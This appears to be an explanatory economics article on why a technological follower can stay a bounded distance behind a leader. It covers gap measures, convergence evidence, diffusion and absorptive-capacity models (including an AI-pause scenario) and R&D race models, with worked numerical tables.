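# Stable gaps in technological competition: when a follower stays behind without falling ever further behind

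## What a stable gap is and how a gap is measured

A gap between two rivals in a technology is stable if it stays above zero and within bounds for years at a time, so that the follower neither catches up nor falls out of reach. Economists have mostly studied gaps between whole countries, asking whether poorer countries approach the income or productivity of richer ones, a process they call convergence. The same question arises for single technologies such as jet engines or computer chips, where the rivals may be states or companies.

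The leader is the actor with the more advanced technology at a given date, and the follower is the rival behind it. The frontier is the best performance anyone has reached by that date. In *Catching Up, Forging Ahead, and Falling Behind*, Abramovitz (1986) called the United States the leader after the Second World War and the other industrial countries of the West followers, which had yet to adopt many American methods. These roles can change over time. Abramovitz cited estimates by the economist Angus Maddison that British output per hour worked was 14 percent above the American figure in 1870, equal to it in 1890 and 19 percent below it in 1913.

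From any starting date, a gap can take five paths:

- It can close, because the follower advances faster than the leader. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito (2006), in *World Technology Usage Lags*, found that Irish income per head in 1950 stood where American income had stood 56 years before. By 2000 Ireland was 13 years behind.
- It can stay stable, moving up and down within bounds. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND model of competition in advanced AI, uses "stable gap" as the name of a scenario.
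- It can widen. Argentina's income lag behind the United States grew from 16 years in 1950 to 59 in 2000. Some leads widen because they are self-reinforcing: being ahead speeds up the leader's further progress relative to the follower's.
- The follower can leapfrog the leader, so that the two exchange places, as the United States did with Britain.
- The follower can exit. It stops developing its own version of the technology and buys from the leader or does without. The growth model in *Catching Up and Falling Behind* (2012) has a counterpart for a whole economy, which stagnates at a minimal level of technology that no longer depends on the frontier.

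Exit and widening can look the same on a chart for a while, because the frontier moves away from the follower in both cases. Telling them apart requires knowing whether the follower still has a programme.

### Lag, ratio and difference

There are three common ways to measure a gap. The time lag is how long ago the leader reached the follower's current performance. The performance ratio is the leader's performance divided by the follower's on the same metric. The level difference is the leader's performance minus the follower's, in the units of that metric.

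Sicherl (1987), in *A New Measure of Disparities in Development*, brought ratios, differences and lags into one framework. A ratio or a difference compares two curves vertically, at one date, while a lag compares them horizontally, at one level of performance. For example, men in his data earned 37 percent more than women in 1976. Men had already reached the women's 1976 real wage in 1969, so women lagged by seven years.

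These measures can disagree about whether a gap is stable. Take a frontier that moves from 4 to 8 to 16, and a follower two doublings behind it:

| Date | Frontier | Follower | Time lag | Performance ratio | Level difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | two doublings | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | two doublings | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 16 | 4 | two doublings | 4 | 12 |

The gap here is stable when measured as a lag or a ratio, but it doubles at every step when measured as a difference. Both descriptions are correct, and which measure matters depends on the use. The difference matters if the outcome of a contest depends on how many kilometres farther one side's sensor reaches. The ratio is probably better if the outcome depends on how much more work one side gets from the same budget.

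The lag and the ratio can also part company, once the pace of the frontier changes. With steady exponential growth, Sicherl's formula links them:

lag = ln(ratio) ÷ growth rate

For a frontier that doubles at regular intervals, this is the same as

ratio = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

A follower that stays eight months behind the leader can still fall further behind in performance. If the frontier doubles every eight months, the leader is one doubling ahead, so the ratio of its performance to the follower's is 2. If the doubling time then falls to four months, the same lag equals two doublings and the ratio rises to 4. The rise takes eight months, because during that time the follower is still repeating the leader's slower growth from before the acceleration.

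Conversely, if the ratio stays at 2 through the same acceleration, the lag falls from eight months to four. Sicherl made the general point that faster growth on both sides shortens the time distance even when the relative disparity does not change. So if the frontier has sped up, a shrinking lag is weak evidence that the follower has become stronger.

The level difference can also shrink because the measure has a maximum. If the leader scores 98 on a test with a maximum of 100, it can gain at most two more points, so almost any improvement by the follower will narrow the difference. That narrowing is due to the test's ceiling at least as much as to the competition between the two.

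A lag describes the past, though people often read it as a forecast. Sicherl distinguished the lag, which is the number of years since the leader was at the follower's present level, from the number of years the follower needs to reach the leader's present level. The follower would draw level within this second period, the catch-up time, only if the leader stopped improving. Suppose the leader's performance is twice the follower's and grows at 5 percent a year, while the follower's grows at 7 percent. The lag is about 14 years and the catch-up time about 10, but because the leader keeps improving, the follower needs about 35 years to draw level. If both grew at the same rate, the follower would never draw level.

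The follower may also slow down as it gets closer to the leader. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses an AI scenario in which the follower is six months behind but would need twelve months to catch a halted leader, because copying helps less and less as the gap narrows. Both figures are assumptions, but they illustrate how much a lag and a catch-up time can differ.

The choice of measure has also changed the conclusions drawn from real data. Comin and colleagues compared the income lags of 138 countries in 1950 and 2000. Countries with longer lags in 1950 tended to shorten them more, although the starting lag explained only 12 percent of the variation. Conventional studies of the period found no general tendency for poor countries to grow faster than rich ones. The two results are compatible because conventional studies compare growth rates over the same years, whereas the lag calculation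 compares a country's growth after 1950 with American growth in the fifty years after the United States had that country's 1950 income. A country could therefore grow no faster than the United States did after 1950 and still shorten its lag, provided the United States had grown more slowly at that earlier stage.

### Resting points and slow closing

A gap that has kept roughly the same size for thirty years may be at an equilibrium, a size to which it returns after a disturbance. Or the follower may be catching up too slowly for the change to show yet. Forecasts depend on which is true, because the follower would stay behind permanently in the first case but eventually reach parity in the second.

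Smith (2024), in *Econometric aspects of convergence*, a survey of the research on income per head, distinguishes long-run paths that are identical, parallel or unrelated. Countries on identical paths end up level. Countries on parallel paths end up growing at the same rate with a fixed ratio between them. On unrelated paths their growth rates differ, and no gap size lasts. A simple equation for the gap itself covers most of this:

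change in G = −β(G − G\*) + shock

G is the logarithm of the performance ratio, G\* is the size toward which the gap moves, and β is the share of the remaining distance that the gap covers each year. If G\* is above zero, the gap tends to settle at that size. If G\* is zero and β is small, the gap is closing slowly. If β is zero, the gap drifts with no tendency toward any size, though it may stay within bounds for decades by chance.

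Smith reports estimates that point to each of the first two possibilities. Fernández-Villaverde, Ohanian and Yao (2023) fitted a growth model to Chinese data and estimated that Chinese productivity catches up at 8 percent a year and settles at 46.7 percent of the American level. At that rate, an economy covers in 20 years about four fifths of the distance to the level where it settles, so a few decades of data should reveal that level. The 46.7 percent figure comes from a calibrated model, though, and nobody has observed China settling there. Müller, Stock and Watson (2022) studied 113 countries from 1900 to 2017 and found some half-lives (the time in which half the distance disappears) so long that a century of data contains essentially no convergence.

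A follower that starts at half the leader's performance and converges toward parity with a half-life of 100 years will reach about 52 percent of the leader's level after 10 years and about 55 percent after 20. An error of a few percentage points in the estimates would hide most of that gain.

A data series much longer than the half-life would distinguish a resting point from slow closing, but few technologies last that long. A disturbance that narrows the gap, such as a theft of designs or a pause by the leader, is more useful. If there is a resting point, the gap should widen again toward its old size, but there is no reason to expect this if the gap was slowly closing. A war or an embargo that sets the follower back is less informative, because the gap should shrink afterwards in either case, at least for a time. Comparing several followers with different starting gaps also helps. If small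 gaps widened and large gaps narrowed toward a similar size, that would be good evidence of a resting point.

Measurement error can produce false evidence of this kind. If an early estimate puts the follower too low by chance, the next will tend to be higher, and the gap will seem to have closed. According to Smith, DeLong (1988) raised this objection to a well-known study of convergence since 1870, whose oldest figures were also its least reliable. Likewise, a single estimate that makes the gap too narrow can look like a disturbance followed by a recovery. Ruling this out requires independent evidence that the disturbance happened. *Interpreting Tests of the Convergence Hypothesis* (Bernard and Durlauf, 1996) showed that cross-section tests correspond to a weaker notion of convergence than time-series tests do, so a comparison across many countries cannot replace a long series for one pair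 of rivals.

### Why the unit and the date matter

The gap between two countries can differ from the gap between their best firms, and both can differ from the gap in the equipment people use. The leader can also change depending on what is being compared. Comin and colleagues measure every country against the United States, and for mobile phones in 2002 many countries have a lag of zero because the United States was not the leader in that technology.

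Abramovitz explained the difference between a technology and the deployed stock by comparing two ages of capital. A machine's chronological age is the time since it was installed, and its technological age is the time since its design was at the frontier. In his simplified leading country the two are equal, because every machine was the best available when it was installed. A follower's stock is technologically older than its chronological age. If a follower bought a frontier machine, the gap measured by its newest machine would vanish, even though most of its output would still come from old equipment.

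Comin and colleagues argue that a country's technology lag depends on how much of a technology it has, as well as whether it has it at all. They count how many years ago the United States last had the same amount per person. By that count, Uruguay in 1990 was 41 years behind in electricity production, and Spain in 2002 was 13 years behind in personal computers, though each country already had the technology. They were responding to the economist David Weil, who had argued that technology lags must be much shorter than income lags. He reasoned that if technology accounted for India's low income, Indian producers would be using American techniques from a century ago, but they plainly have computers and mobile phones.

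Over the same two centuries, the gap has been closing when measured by when technologies arrive, but has stayed roughly stable when measured by how intensively they are used. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) puts the average adoption lag at 42 years and the intensity of use in non-Western countries at 47 percent of the Western level. *How do new technologies diffuse*, a working paper of the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) on 31 technologies in 139 countries, finds similar averages of 41 years and 53 percent, and reports that adoption lags have declined. According to WIPO's *How Intensively Are New Technologies Used?*, the shortfall in intensity of use has stayed much the same since the age of railways and the telegraph, with mobile communications as the major exception.

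Dates raise a similar problem for weapons and engines, whose histories often record "firsts". If a leader tests a prototype in year 0 and puts the finished system into service in year 5, while the follower tests its prototype in year 4 and reaches service in year 15, the lag is four years by prototype and ten by service. Comparing the follower's test with the leader's entry into service would wrongly put the follower a year ahead. Prototype dates mostly show when each side solved the design problem, while service dates also reflect production, testing and training. Either can be the right choice, as long as the comparison uses the same one for both sides.

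A follower that knows a thing can be done, and has done it once, can still take as long as the ten years in that example. The delay depends partly on what reaches it from the leader. Diffusion is the passage of knowledge from leader to follower by publication, trade, hiring, imitation or theft. Absorptive capacity is the follower's ability to understand and use that knowledge. Abramovitz used a broader idea for countries, "social capability", which included education and industrial and financial institutions, but he conceded that no one knew quite what it meant or how to measure it. Tacit knowledge is know-how that people learn by practice and can't get from documents or the finished product. Because of it, a follower that has the blueprints, or even the machine itself, may still be unable to build one that works as well.

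### When a gap counts as stable

To call a rivalry a stable gap, one has to name a measure and a period and show that the gap, so measured, stayed within bounds above zero throughout. The same rule applies to nuclear arms, Soviet computers, jet engines, chips and AI models, though the available measures differ considerably.

Any finite series has a highest and a lowest value, so every measured gap stays within some bounds. For a gap to count as stable, its range should be modest relative to its size, and it should not drift steadily from one end of the range to the other. A lag that varies between five and seven years over three decades qualifies, but one that starts at nine years and ends at two does not, even if it never reaches zero.

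Whether a gap appears stable can also depend on the period measured. Among the 16 industrial countries in Abramovitz's data, the rank correlation between initial productivity and later growth was −0.92 for 1950 to 1979, so countries that started further behind almost always grew faster. For 1938 to 1950, years of war and recovery, the correlation was +0.48, and the countries already ahead tended to pull further away. A period shorter than the lag is especially weak evidence because it ends before the follower reaches the leader's starting level.

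When two measures of a gap disagree, the conclusion has to state both results. The follower in the doubling example has a stable lag and a stable ratio but a widening difference. Calling a gap a resting point is a stronger claim than calling it stable, and it requires evidence that the gap returned to its earlier size after something had narrowed it.

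## How copying can hold a follower at a fixed distance

The further behind a follower is, the more it has left to learn from the leader. A follower that copies may therefore speed up as the gap widens and slow down as it narrows. If so, the gap can settle at a size where both sides advance at the same pace, even though the leader does far more research of its own. Economists have used models of this kind since the 1960s, and some recent work on AI uses the same mathematics.

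### Constant speeds

Gan gives the simplest version, in a paper on agreements to pause AI development. G is the gap in capability, expressed as a level difference. Three things change it each month:

- The leader's progress widens it by v.
- The follower's own research narrows it by a.
- Diffusion narrows it by dG, where d is the share of the gap that copying closes in a month.

Together these give

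change in G = v − a − dG

The gap stops changing when copying exactly makes up for the leader's faster research, so that dG equals v − a. It therefore settles at

G at rest = (v − a) ÷ d

Suppose the leader gains 1 unit of capability a month, the follower's own research adds 0.2 units, and copying closes 10 percent of the gap a month. The gap then moves toward 8 units from either side:

| Gap | Follower's gain from copying | Follower's gain from own research | Leader's gain | Change in gap |
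|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.0 | +0.4 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 12 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | −0.4 |

The leader takes eight months to cover 8 units, so the time lag settles at eight months. Dividing the resting gap by the leader's speed gives the general formula:

lag at rest = (1 − a/v) ÷ d

In this example, a follower with no research of its own would settle ten months behind. No follower copying at this rate can settle further back, because the steady lag never exceeds 1/d. By the same limit, if a lag has stayed at 20 years and this law holds, copying closes at most 5 percent of the gap a year.

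The ceiling also means that the lag depends only weakly on the leader's speed. If the leader doubles its pace and the follower's own research does not change, the resting gap grows from 8 units to 18, while the lag grows from eight months to nine. The significance of the extra 10 units depends on the scale. If each unit is a doubling of performance, the ratio between the leader's performance and the follower's rises about a thousandfold. If the units measure raw performance, that ratio drifts toward 1 as both sides improve.

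The law has the same form as the resting-point equation in the previous section, with d in place of β. In the example, half of any deviation disappears in about seven months. If a theft of designs cut the gap from 8 units to 4, the gap would grow back to 6 after about seven months and to 7 after about fourteen.

The gap stays above zero only if the leader advances at least as fast as the follower does through its own research. If the leader in the example slowed to 0.5 units a month, the gap would shrink to 3 units and stay there. If the leader slowed to 0.1, which is less than the 0.2 the follower gains from its own research, the follower would pass it after about 22 months.

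### Why catching up takes longer than the lag

Suppose the leader in the example stops when it is 8 units ahead. The follower is advancing at 1 unit a month at that point, but it slows down as the gap shrinks because there is less left to copy. It covers the first 4 units in about five months and the last 4 in about eleven. Catching up therefore takes 16 months, which is twice the lag and twice as long as it would take at a steady 1 unit a month.

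Gan's formula for a halted leader is

catch-up time = ln(1 + dG/a) ÷ d

The term dG/a is the ratio of the follower's gain from copying to its gain from its own research when the leader stops. If the follower relied entirely on its own research and kept a constant speed, the catch-up time would equal the lag. If it relied entirely on copying, it would never fully catch up, because each month it would close only a fraction of the remaining gap.

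The calibration behind the previous section's figures of six and twelve months works backwards from this result. Gan took the lag and the catch-up time from judgements by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes forecasts and scenarios about AI, and solved for the rates that would produce them. In his solution, diffusion closes 10.6 percent of the gap each month and initially accounts for 81 percent of the follower's progress.

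The 81 percent figure is calculated from illustrative inputs, so it is not evidence about how much any actual AI developer copies. It is also sensitive to those inputs. In the constant-speed formula, a twelve-month catch-up time implies a diffusion share of 94 percent if the lag is four months, 80 percent if it is six, and 58 percent if it is eight. Under this law, a follower with a short lag and a long catch-up time must depend heavily on copying.

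Two followers with the same lag can therefore take very different amounts of time to catch up. Gan kept the lag at six months and the follower's initial speed unchanged, but replaced some of the copying with more of the follower's own research. When the diffusion share fell from 81 to 41 percent, the catch-up time fell from 12.0 months to 7.6. With no diffusion, it was 6.0 months.

The catch-up time can also fall while the capability gap stays the same. Gan considered a pause in which both sides stop improving their AI but keep adding computing power. A follower that secretly resumed work at the start of the pause would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen capability level. If it waited two years, it would need only 5.7 months, because by then it could run its own research much faster.

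A leader that wants a longer lead can try to slow either of the follower's two sources of progress. In Gan's full model, halving the rate of diffusion lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, and slowing the follower's own research by a quarter lengthens it to 13.5. These cuts differ in size, so the results do not show which is more effective. For small cuts of equal proportion, the constant-speed formula gives nearly the same increase for both, about 0.6 months for a 10 percent cut.

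In this calibration, the follower's own research runs at only about 13 percent of the leader's full-speed pace at the same capability and date. The leader could therefore cut the share of its computing power that goes to research from 50 percent to about 0.86 percent without ever being passed. The cut can be this large partly because the calibration assumes that research speed rises only with the square root of computing power. At that minimum, though, the catch-up time would drop almost to zero, so the lead would provide little margin of safety. The full calibration also lets AI speed up AI research, so its gap does not settle at a constant size. The resting-point formula applies only while speeds are steady.

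### When the frontier grows by a percentage

Many technologies improve by a percentage each year instead of a fixed amount. Nelson and Phelps (1966) modelled that case in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, focusing on the gap between the technology an economy uses and the best technology that existing knowledge would allow. Their evidence came from American agriculture, where better-educated farmers tended to adopt profitable innovations earlier. Nelson and Phelps argued that education helped these farmers judge which new methods would be profitable, but granted that some of the correlation might come from having grown up in prosperous, progressive farming families.

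Their first model assumes a time lag. Technology in use equals the frontier of w years ago, and w is smaller where people are better educated. They were not satisfied with this model because the lag should also depend on how profitable the unused techniques are, since a follower has more reason to adopt them quickly when it is missing more profit.

In their second model the follower's technology level, A, rises each year by a share c of its distance from the frontier, T:

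change in A = c(T − A)

The share c depends on education, and serves here as a measure of absorptive capacity. If the frontier grows at rate g, the gap settles when the follower also grows at rate g. Dividing the equation by A gives the follower's growth rate as c(T/A − 1). Setting this equal to g gives

A/T at rest = c ÷ (c + g)

With c at 5 percent a year, the results for different frontiers are:

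| Frontier growth per year | Follower's level as a share of the frontier | Time lag |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.83 | 18 years |
| 2% | 0.71 | 17 years |
| 5% | 0.50 | 14 years |
| 20% | 0.20 | 8 years |

When the frontier grows faster, the follower is fewer years behind but has a smaller fraction of the leader's performance. From the top of the table to the bottom, the lag falls from 18 years to eight, while the follower's performance falls from more than four fifths of the leader's to one fifth. As in the constant-speed law, the lag has a ceiling, here 1/c, or 20 years. The lag approaches this ceiling as frontier growth falls toward zero and the follower's performance approaches the leader's.

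When the frontier speeds up, the follower ends up much further behind in the first model than in the second. If the lag stayed at 17 years while frontier growth rose from 2 to 20 percent a year, the follower's level would eventually fall from 0.71 of the frontier to about 0.03. In the second model it would fall only to 0.20, because the larger gap makes copying more productive.

This second model is mathematically the constant-speed law applied to a follower that does no research of its own and a leader whose yearly gains keep growing. The level difference therefore keeps growing, as in the doubling example of the previous section, while the lag and the ratio settle at fixed values. Of the three measures, only the lag settles in both models.

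The ratio can take a long time to settle. With c at 5 percent and g at 2 percent, any deviation from the resting ratio takes about ten years to halve. If the frontier grows at 20 percent instead, it takes less than three years. A few years of data could therefore be enough to detect a resting point in a fast-moving technology, but probably not in a slow one.

Absorptive capacity also matters more when the frontier moves quickly. Raising c by a tenth lifts the follower's resting level by about 3 percent if the frontier grows at 2 percent, and by about 8 percent if it grows at 20 percent. If the frontier stood still, extra education would bring no lasting gain, since the follower would eventually reach the frontier anyway. Nelson and Phelps made this dependence on the frontier's speed the main point of their paper.

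*Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025) suggests extending a larger model by applying the same law to countries that import AI instead of developing it. The speed at which a country approaches the global frontier would depend on its openness to trade and foreign investment or on its absorptive capacity. The paper does not estimate that speed.

### When copying gets harder with distance

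In both laws so far, the further the follower falls behind, the more copying adds to its growth, without limit. With c at 5 percent, a follower at a tenth of the frontier's level would grow by 45 percent a year from copying alone. Few followers that far behind have the engineers, suppliers or machinery to copy that fast. If copying instead weakens with distance, there may be no gap at which the follower settles.

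Benhabib and Spiegel (1994) had applied the Nelson-Phelps idea to countries, with schooling setting the speed of catch-up. Benhabib and Spiegel (2002), in *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion*, then compared it with an alternative, known as logistic diffusion. Their equation has a term for the follower's own innovation as well as one for copying:

follower's growth = own rate + c(1 − A/T)

In the Nelson-Phelps form, the last term would be c(T/A − 1). The two forms give almost the same growth close to the frontier. When the follower is at 90 percent of the leader's level, copying adds 0.11c to its growth in the Nelson-Phelps form and 0.10c in the logistic form. At 10 percent of the leader's level, it adds 9c in the first and 0.9c in the second. Logistic copying adds at most c, however far behind the follower is.

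That limit creates a threshold. The follower can keep pace only if its own rate plus c exceeds the leader's growth rate, g. If it does, the ratio settles at

A/T at rest = 1 − (g − own rate) ÷ c

Take a frontier that grows at 2 percent a year and a follower whose own innovation adds 0.5 percent:

| c | A/T at rest, Nelson-Phelps form | A/T at rest, logistic form |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.67 | 0.50 |
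| 1% | 0.40 | none: the ratio falls toward zero |

In the bottom right case, the follower's growth can never exceed 1.5 percent, so the leader always pulls away, though slowly. A follower that started at half the leader's level would fall to 0.41 of the leader's level after 20 years and to 0.25 after about 80. In a short or noisy series, this decline could easily be mistaken for a stable gap.

Under the logistic form, a faster frontier lengthens the lag. In the case with c at 3 percent, the follower settles at half the leader's level, about 35 years behind. If frontier growth rises to 3 percent, the follower settles at 17 percent of the leader's level, about 60 years behind. Above 3.5 percent, the gap never stabilizes. The earlier result, that a faster frontier shortens the lag, therefore depends on copying becoming steadily more powerful with distance.

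Which form is more plausible depends largely on what copying costs a follower that is very far behind. Benhabib and Spiegel illustrated this with a growth model by Robert Barro and Xavier Sala-i-Martin, in which a poorer region pays to imitate the products of a richer one. The cost of imitation falls toward zero the further behind the follower is, so every follower ends up growing as fast as the leader. Benhabib and Spiegel kept the falling cost but added a minimum. A follower that earns too little from imitation to cover that minimum falls behind for good.

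For single technologies, a floor of this kind seems the more realistic assumption. A company without clean rooms, test equipment or trained staff has to acquire them before it can copy an advanced product, no matter how much it could learn from that product. The floor is probably lower for knowledge that travels as text or software. A small stable gap is weak evidence of whether a floor exists, because the forms with and without one differ so little near the frontier. Followers that have suffered large setbacks or entered late provide better evidence.

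### The cross-country test

Benhabib and Spiegel tested the two forms on data from 84 countries between 1960 and 1995. They measured technology by total factor productivity, the part of output that the quantities of labour and capital do not explain, and treated the United States as the leader. They used average years of schooling among people over 25 as a measure of the ability both to innovate and to copy. Their equation had a parameter, s, which equals −1 in the Nelson-Phelps form and 1 in the logistic form. A follower can fall behind without limit only if s is above zero.

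In their preferred version, s was 3.2, with a standard error of 1.9. This is consistent with the logistic form but distinguishable from zero only at the 10 percent significance level. When they used average schooling over the period instead of schooling in 1960, s was close to 1 but no longer distinguishable from zero. The estimates somewhat favor the logistic form but do not establish that gaps can grow without limit.

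They calculated from these estimates that a country needed an average of 1.78 years of schooling in 1960 to keep up with American productivity growth. Twenty-seven countries fell below this level, and 22 of them did grow more slowly than the United States over the next 35 years. The exceptions were Botswana, India, Indonesia, Pakistan and Syria. By 1995 the threshold had risen to 1.95 years because Americans had more schooling, but only Mali, Mozambique, Nepal and Niger were still below it.

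The figure of 22 out of 27 is less impressive than it looks. Benhabib and Spiegel compared it with the whole sample, in which they counted 49 countries that grew faster than the United States, but their own table of growth rates lists only 32 that grew faster and 51 that grew more slowly. By the table, 81 percent of the countries below the threshold fell further behind, compared with 52 percent of those above it. The difference is still substantial, but falling behind was common in both groups. Benhabib and Spiegel also estimated the threshold from the same 35 years of growth that they used it to predict, and they said that the comparison was not a formal test.

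The threshold is uncertain. Other versions of the equation that also used schooling in 1960 gave thresholds between 1.29 and 2.75 years, and one version gave no usable threshold because it implied that schooling reduced a country's own innovation. The catch-up effect remained with controls for geography, life expectancy and openness to trade, but the separate effect of schooling weakened and in several versions was indistinguishable from zero. The published version of *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion*, a 2005 handbook chapter, again favours the logistic form.

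Later work supports a role for skills but doesn't settle how large it is. In *Cognitive Skills, Innovation and Technology Diffusion*, Messinis and Ahmed (2012) re-examined the model with a new index of human capital for 1970 to 2003 and found that cognitive skills mattered for both innovation and diffusion. Stokey's *Catching Up and Falling Behind* presents a growth model that also allows permanent stagnation. In that model, policies to bring in foreign technology accelerated growth much more than subsidies to human capital did. The result comes from a calibrated model, but it suggests that a follower's access to the leader's technology may matter more than its general level of education.

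These findings may not apply to a single rivalry, because total factor productivity reflects a country's institutions, wars and natural resources as well as its technology. The test provides stronger evidence that distance can weaken copying than it does for any particular threshold in jet engines or chips.

### What a bounded gap requires

The gap stays above zero only if the leader advances at least as fast as the follower could through its own research from the same position. If the leader is slower than that, the follower would overtake it even without copying, and copying only makes this happen sooner.

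Without diffusion of technology from the leader, a follower with slower research falls behind indefinitely. If the benefit of copying grows in proportion to the gap, any constant rate of diffusion, however low, limits the gap, although a low rate allows a very large one. If the benefit levels off as the gap widens, the rate also has to exceed the difference between the leader's growth and the growth from the follower's own research. In that case, the gap can start growing without limit if the leader accelerates, the follower's access to the leader's technology is cut, or its own research declines.

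All of these results assume constant rates. Nelson and Phelps called their models partial and "excessively simple", and they took the growth of the frontier as given. Gan likewise fixed the path of the follower's research and let computing power grow on a set schedule. Real rivals choose how much to spend. Benhabib and Spiegel asked why a follower would pay for innovation if it could wait and get the leader's knowledge for free, and they concluded that copying must have costs too. A leader whose discoveries soon reach its rivals also has reason to spend less or guard its work more closely, and either response would change where the gap settles.

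## How rivals' investment choices widen or narrow a lead

Rivals tend to spend more on research when they have more to gain from it. If the leader has more to gain from the next innovation than the follower, it will usually outspend the follower and extend its lead, but the lead should shrink if the follower has more to gain. Economists have modelled both cases, mostly for two firms competing for profit, and their results depend heavily on what they assume about the rivalry.

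### Two opposing incentives

*Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, Gilbert's (2006) survey of this research, defines a firm's incentive to innovate as the difference between its profits with and without investing in research. For a leader that dominates its market, this difference depends on what the follower would do.

If the follower fails to innovate, the leader keeps its existing profits without doing anything, so innovating gains it only the increase over those profits. Economists call this the replacement effect. If the follower succeeds and the leader has not innovated, the leader loses its monopoly. Two competing firms usually earn less in total than a monopolist, so the leader has more to lose than the follower has to gain, which is called the efficiency effect.

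Suppose a leader earns 10 a year from an existing product and its follower earns nothing. A new product would raise the leader's profit to 12. If the follower introduced it instead, the follower would earn 6 and the leader 3.

| Firm | Yearly gain from introducing the new product |
|---|---|
| Leader, if the follower would otherwise fail | 12 − 10 = 2 |
| Follower | 6 − 0 = 6 |
| Leader, if the follower would otherwise succeed | 12 − 3 = 9 |

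The leader has the stronger incentive if it thinks the follower's chance of success is above 57 percent, and the weaker one if it thinks the chance is lower.

In Richard Gilbert and David Newbery's 1982 model, the firm that invests most is sure to win the patent, so a monopolist can outbid any challenger and remain a monopolist. Reinganum (1984), in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, instead assumed that investment raises the chance of success without guaranteeing it. Under that assumption, the incumbent invests less than the challenger and wins the patent less than half the time.

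Gilbert traces the same finding in Reinganum's 1983 paper to the replacement effect. The finding holds most clearly for a "drastic" innovation, one so much better that the old product no longer limits what the winner can charge. If the old product remains a close substitute, the efficiency effect can outweigh the replacement effect even when success is uncertain. Gilbert reports that it is easy to construct examples in which the incumbent invests at more than twice the rate of a potential entrant.

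In a 1985 extension, Reinganum considered a series of drastic innovations and many challengers. Each challenger invests more than the current incumbent, so leadership tends to change hands. This repeated leapfrogging differs from a stable gap. A model of how far apart two rivals stay has to include the distance between them as a variable.

### When leads grow

If research is predictable, even a small lead can end a race. Gilbert describes models in which a firm makes a discovery once its total research passes a known threshold. A leader far enough ahead can guarantee that it will make the discovery first, so the follower drops out. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), a follower whose chance of winning is almost as good as the leader's still gives up unless it can jump ahead.

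Uncertainty gives the follower a reason to continue, but the follower may still put in less effort than the leader. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) found that the leader works harder than the follower and that both work harder as the gap narrows. This result depends on a final prize, which many technologies lack. The leader needs fewer successes to win the prize, while a success for the follower mostly brings it back into a close, expensive contest.

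In *A Model of the Evolution of Duopoly*, Budd, Harris and Vickers (1993) found that the gap between two competing firms tends to move in whichever direction raises their combined payoff, meaning their profits minus their research spending. Suppose another step ahead would add 3 to the leader's profit and take 1 from the follower's. The leader would pay up to 3 to take the step, but the follower would pay only up to 1 to prevent it, so the gap will probably grow. If the step instead added 1 to the leader's profit and took 3 from the follower's, the follower would have more at stake.

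Research costs can reverse this. The firms' efforts change the gap, and how they expect the gap to change affects their efforts, so some patterns sustain themselves. Budd and colleagues found in simulations that the follower may work harder than the leader even when every other effect favours the leader.

A lead can also grow through learning by doing. Each unit a firm produces lowers its costs, so the firm that has produced more can charge less and win the next order. In 1994, Luís Cabral and Michael Riordan gave sufficient conditions for the leader to pull further ahead this way. But if costs stop falling after enough production, a follower that stays in the market can eventually reach the same cost, so the lead may be temporary.

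A lead can also grow when both sides spend the same amount. *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect* (Cabral, 2000) models firms that each have a fixed research budget and a choice of two research paths. Firms on the same path succeed or fail together, which leaves the gap unchanged, while firms on different paths succeed independently. The follower therefore wants to choose a different path from the leader, and the leader wants to choose the same path as the follower. When one path is slightly better, the follower chooses the worse path more often than the leader does, so the gap grows on average.

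Cabral's result applies only when the two paths are nearly equal and, in the basic version, when the leader is already well ahead. If one path is much better, the follower finds the other too unpromising to be worth the risk. Both firms then take the better path, and the gap between them stays the same.

### When leads shrink or fluctuate

A leader may spend less on research because it has already accumulated so much knowledge. Doraszelski (2003) assumed that a firm's chance of a discovery depends on all its past research as well as its current spending. According to Gilbert's account of the simulations, a leader can then cut spending while the follower spends more to catch up. The follower always outspends the leader if extra experience brings diminishing returns, but if returns are increasing, it does so only once it has built up enough knowledge of its own.

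Philippe Aghion and co-authors, in papers published in 2001 and 2005, modelled innovation as a ladder that firms climb one step at a time. Chen and Ming (2022) use a similar model in *R&D Heterogeneity and Countercyclical Productivity Dispersion*. Profit depends only on the gap between firms. Level firms have a strong reason to innovate, because a lead lets them escape competition with each other. A follower can advance through its own research or by imitation, which gives it an extra chance of moving up a step at no cost. The lead can narrow because the model assumes that a follower can climb faster than the leader, either with the help of imitation or because the leader reduces its effort.

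Hörner (2004), in *A Perpetual Race to Stay Ahead*, studied two firms that compete to innovate indefinitely. A firm invests when it is far enough ahead to secure a lasting lead, and also when it is behind, either to regain the lead or to stop its rival from getting out of reach. Competition is therefore not always fiercest when the firms are close. The lead can change hands for a time, but one firm may eventually get far enough ahead to keep it.

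In *Two Ways to the Top*, the follower can choose a riskier kind of research in which one success takes it past the leader, and it does so when the gap is large. Making the risky research cheaper increases the follower's effort at large gaps but reduces its effort at small ones, because falling behind now does it less harm. The leader also has less to gain from a large lead, since the follower might erase it with a single success.

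### A gap that moves in steps

Two rates are enough to show when a ladder model has a long-run average gap. Suppose the gap rises by one step at rate p and, whenever it is above zero, falls by one step at rate q. Over a long period it must move up from any given size about as often as it moves back down. Each gap size is therefore p/q times as common as the size one step smaller. If p is below q, this gives

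long-run average gap = p ÷ (q − p)

With p at 2 steps a year and q at 3, the average is 2 steps. It grows quickly as p approaches q:

| p | q | Share of time with no gap | Long-run average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 67% | 0.5 steps |
| 2 | 3 | 33% | 2 steps |
| 2.7 | 3 | 10% | 9 steps |
| 2.9 | 3 | 3% | 29 steps |
| 3 or more | 3 | none that lasts | none |

If p equals q, the gap keeps returning to zero, but it grows so large between returns that it has no long-run average. If p is greater than q, the gap grows by an average of p − q steps a year.

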